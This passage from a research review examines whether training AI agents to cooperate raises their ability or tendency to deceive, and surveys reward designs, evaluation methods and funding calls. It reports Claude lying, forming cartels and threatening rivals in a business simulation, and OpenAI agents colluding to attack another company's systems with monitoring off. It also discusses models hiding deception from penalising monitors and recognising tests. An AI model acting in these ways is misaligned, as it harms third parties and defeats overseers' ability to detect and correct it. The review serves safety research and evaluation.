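Unconditional kindness is also not a good target. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, another call for proposals, distinguishes cooperativeness from pure altruism. Few people would use an agent that always cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma, because others could exploit it. The Foundation wants agents that can benefit from cooperation even when exploiters are present. It also asks researchers to test whether cooperative tendencies survive further training.

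However, training a model to resist exploiters can lead it to misbehave. Anderson (2026), a research strategist at the Foundation, describes one case in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist adversarial agents, Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which models run competing businesses. Anthropic attributed this to the combination of the new training and training on business tasks. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic removed both from the training of Claude Opus 4.8.

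This is some of the most direct evidence that a change in training can make a leading model more or less likely to deceive. It doesn't separate the effect of learning to resist exploitation from the effect of business training. It also doesn't show that the model became better at deceiving, since the training may only have made it more likely to use an ability it already had.

A commenter on the staff member's post suggested that the AI system best at building trust probably can't also be the best at lying. That may hold for an agent that treats everyone alike, but it is less convincing for one that can tell its partners apart. Meulemans and colleagues' agents cooperated with each other and extorted naive learners.

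### Choosing what to reward

Rewarding agents for a shared result removes their reason to deceive each other, whereas mixed motives can create one even when nobody intends it. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent with partly conflicting interests learned to manipulate others through a shared communication channel. On this evidence, shared rewards seem safer for training agents that will work in the same team.

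But Anderson warns that every way of rewarding groups of agents has its own hazards:

| Reward | Possible problems |
|---|---|
| A shared result | Agents abandon their own task to follow the group, collude, or communicate in ways people can't read |
| Each agent's contribution to the result | Agents let others do the work, claim false credit, or hide what they are doing |
| Success against other agents | Agents lie, seek power over others, or exploit them |

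The concern about shared results comes partly from a real case. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work independently found ways to coordinate and attacked another company's systems together. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under another agent's direction helped make them defer to their peers. Some agents justified continuing the attack by saying that others were taking part.

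Anderson acknowledges that many details are unclear, partly because outside investigations were still under way in August 2026. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring for the evaluation and was using models less likely to refuse cyberattacks. The case therefore can't show how much the cooperative training contributed. If OpenAI is right, the danger came less from a better understanding of other minds than from a habit of going along with the group, which honest agents could also acquire.

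Training with shared rewards also prepares agents poorly for dealing with unfamiliar agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* notes that AI systems increasingly meet agents whose interests only partly match their own. An agent trained only with teammates that share its reward has had no reason to learn to detect deception. Teaching it to do so may require training it with deceptive agents, and it could learn to imitate them.

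Researchers can use more than one reward. Hammond and colleagues propose a sequence of gradually harder training tasks that encourage cooperative tendencies as well as skills. They also ask whether rewarding agents for beating others makes them more prone to conflict than rewarding them for their own results. Sarkadi and Lewis found that deception was stable only among agents whose goal was to outdo others, which suggests that such rewards might make agents more prone to conflict.

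### Testing for deception after cooperative training

The most direct remedy is to test a model's ability and tendency to deceive each time developers train it to cooperate, and to compare the results with those of a control model. Games such as the prisoner's dilemma are poor tests for this. The Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* points out that models have probably read about these games, that small changes in wording can alter their behaviour, and that they may recognise a test. A model may also seem cooperative only because it isn't good enough at pursuing its own interests.

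The Cooperative AI Foundation instead proposes measuring separate properties, including theory of mind, trustworthiness and the ability to deceive, with many different tasks for each. Testers can measure the ability to deceive only if they give the model a reason to do it. They can measure the tendency to deceive with what Hammond and colleagues call a honeypot, a situation in which the model has an opportunity to misbehave and seems to be unobserved.

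What developers should do depends on whether cooperative training has made a model more able to deceive or more inclined to. If only its ability has increased, the main risk is that someone will later give it a motive through an instruction or further training. Developers could then limit who can retrain it and repeat the tests after each later stage. If only its inclination has increased, honesty training or a different reward is the more obvious response.

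Researchers should score cooperation, negotiation and deception separately. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for assessing AI systems, groups all three as social skills, though it notes that deception could be considered harmful in some contexts. If the scores were combined, a model that became better at lying could raise its overall social skill score without becoming any better at cooperating.

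Tests for deception should also stay out of training. Anderson argues that adding a language model to penalise bad behaviour won't solve the problem while that behaviour still earns a high reward, because models may learn to hide it. If they do, a test for deception would measure how well a model hides its deception.

### What funders and laboratories are doing

The Cooperative AI Foundation gives high priority to research on the abilities and tendencies that affect cooperation. It says it is particularly likely to fund measurements that separate desirable uses of an ability from harmful ones. An earlier $500,000 grant from the foundation helped set up Vincent Conitzer's Carnegie Mellon laboratory, which took part in the CoopEval study.

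Larger funders have since joined. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a joint call for research proposals with the Cooperative AI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Google.org and ARIA, a British research agency, offering up to $10 million in funding. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* offers grants of up to $1 million for projects lasting one or two years. Applications closed in August, and the funders planned to announce decisions in autumn 2026.

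The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* focuses mainly on large groups of agents deployed by different people or organisations. Its priorities include realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces, and research on how groups of agents acquire abilities and how they fail. Such environments could help researchers test whether cooperative training makes agents better at deceiving unfamiliar partners, if their experiments include a control group.

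AI companies have strong incentives to train agents to work in teams, because teams can take on larger tasks. Anderson expects this training to become more common and more complex, but companies' published tests have not kept up. In August 2026, Anderson found that the reports accompanying new models included only one multi-agent test, Vending Bench Arena, apart from some basic ability tests for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.
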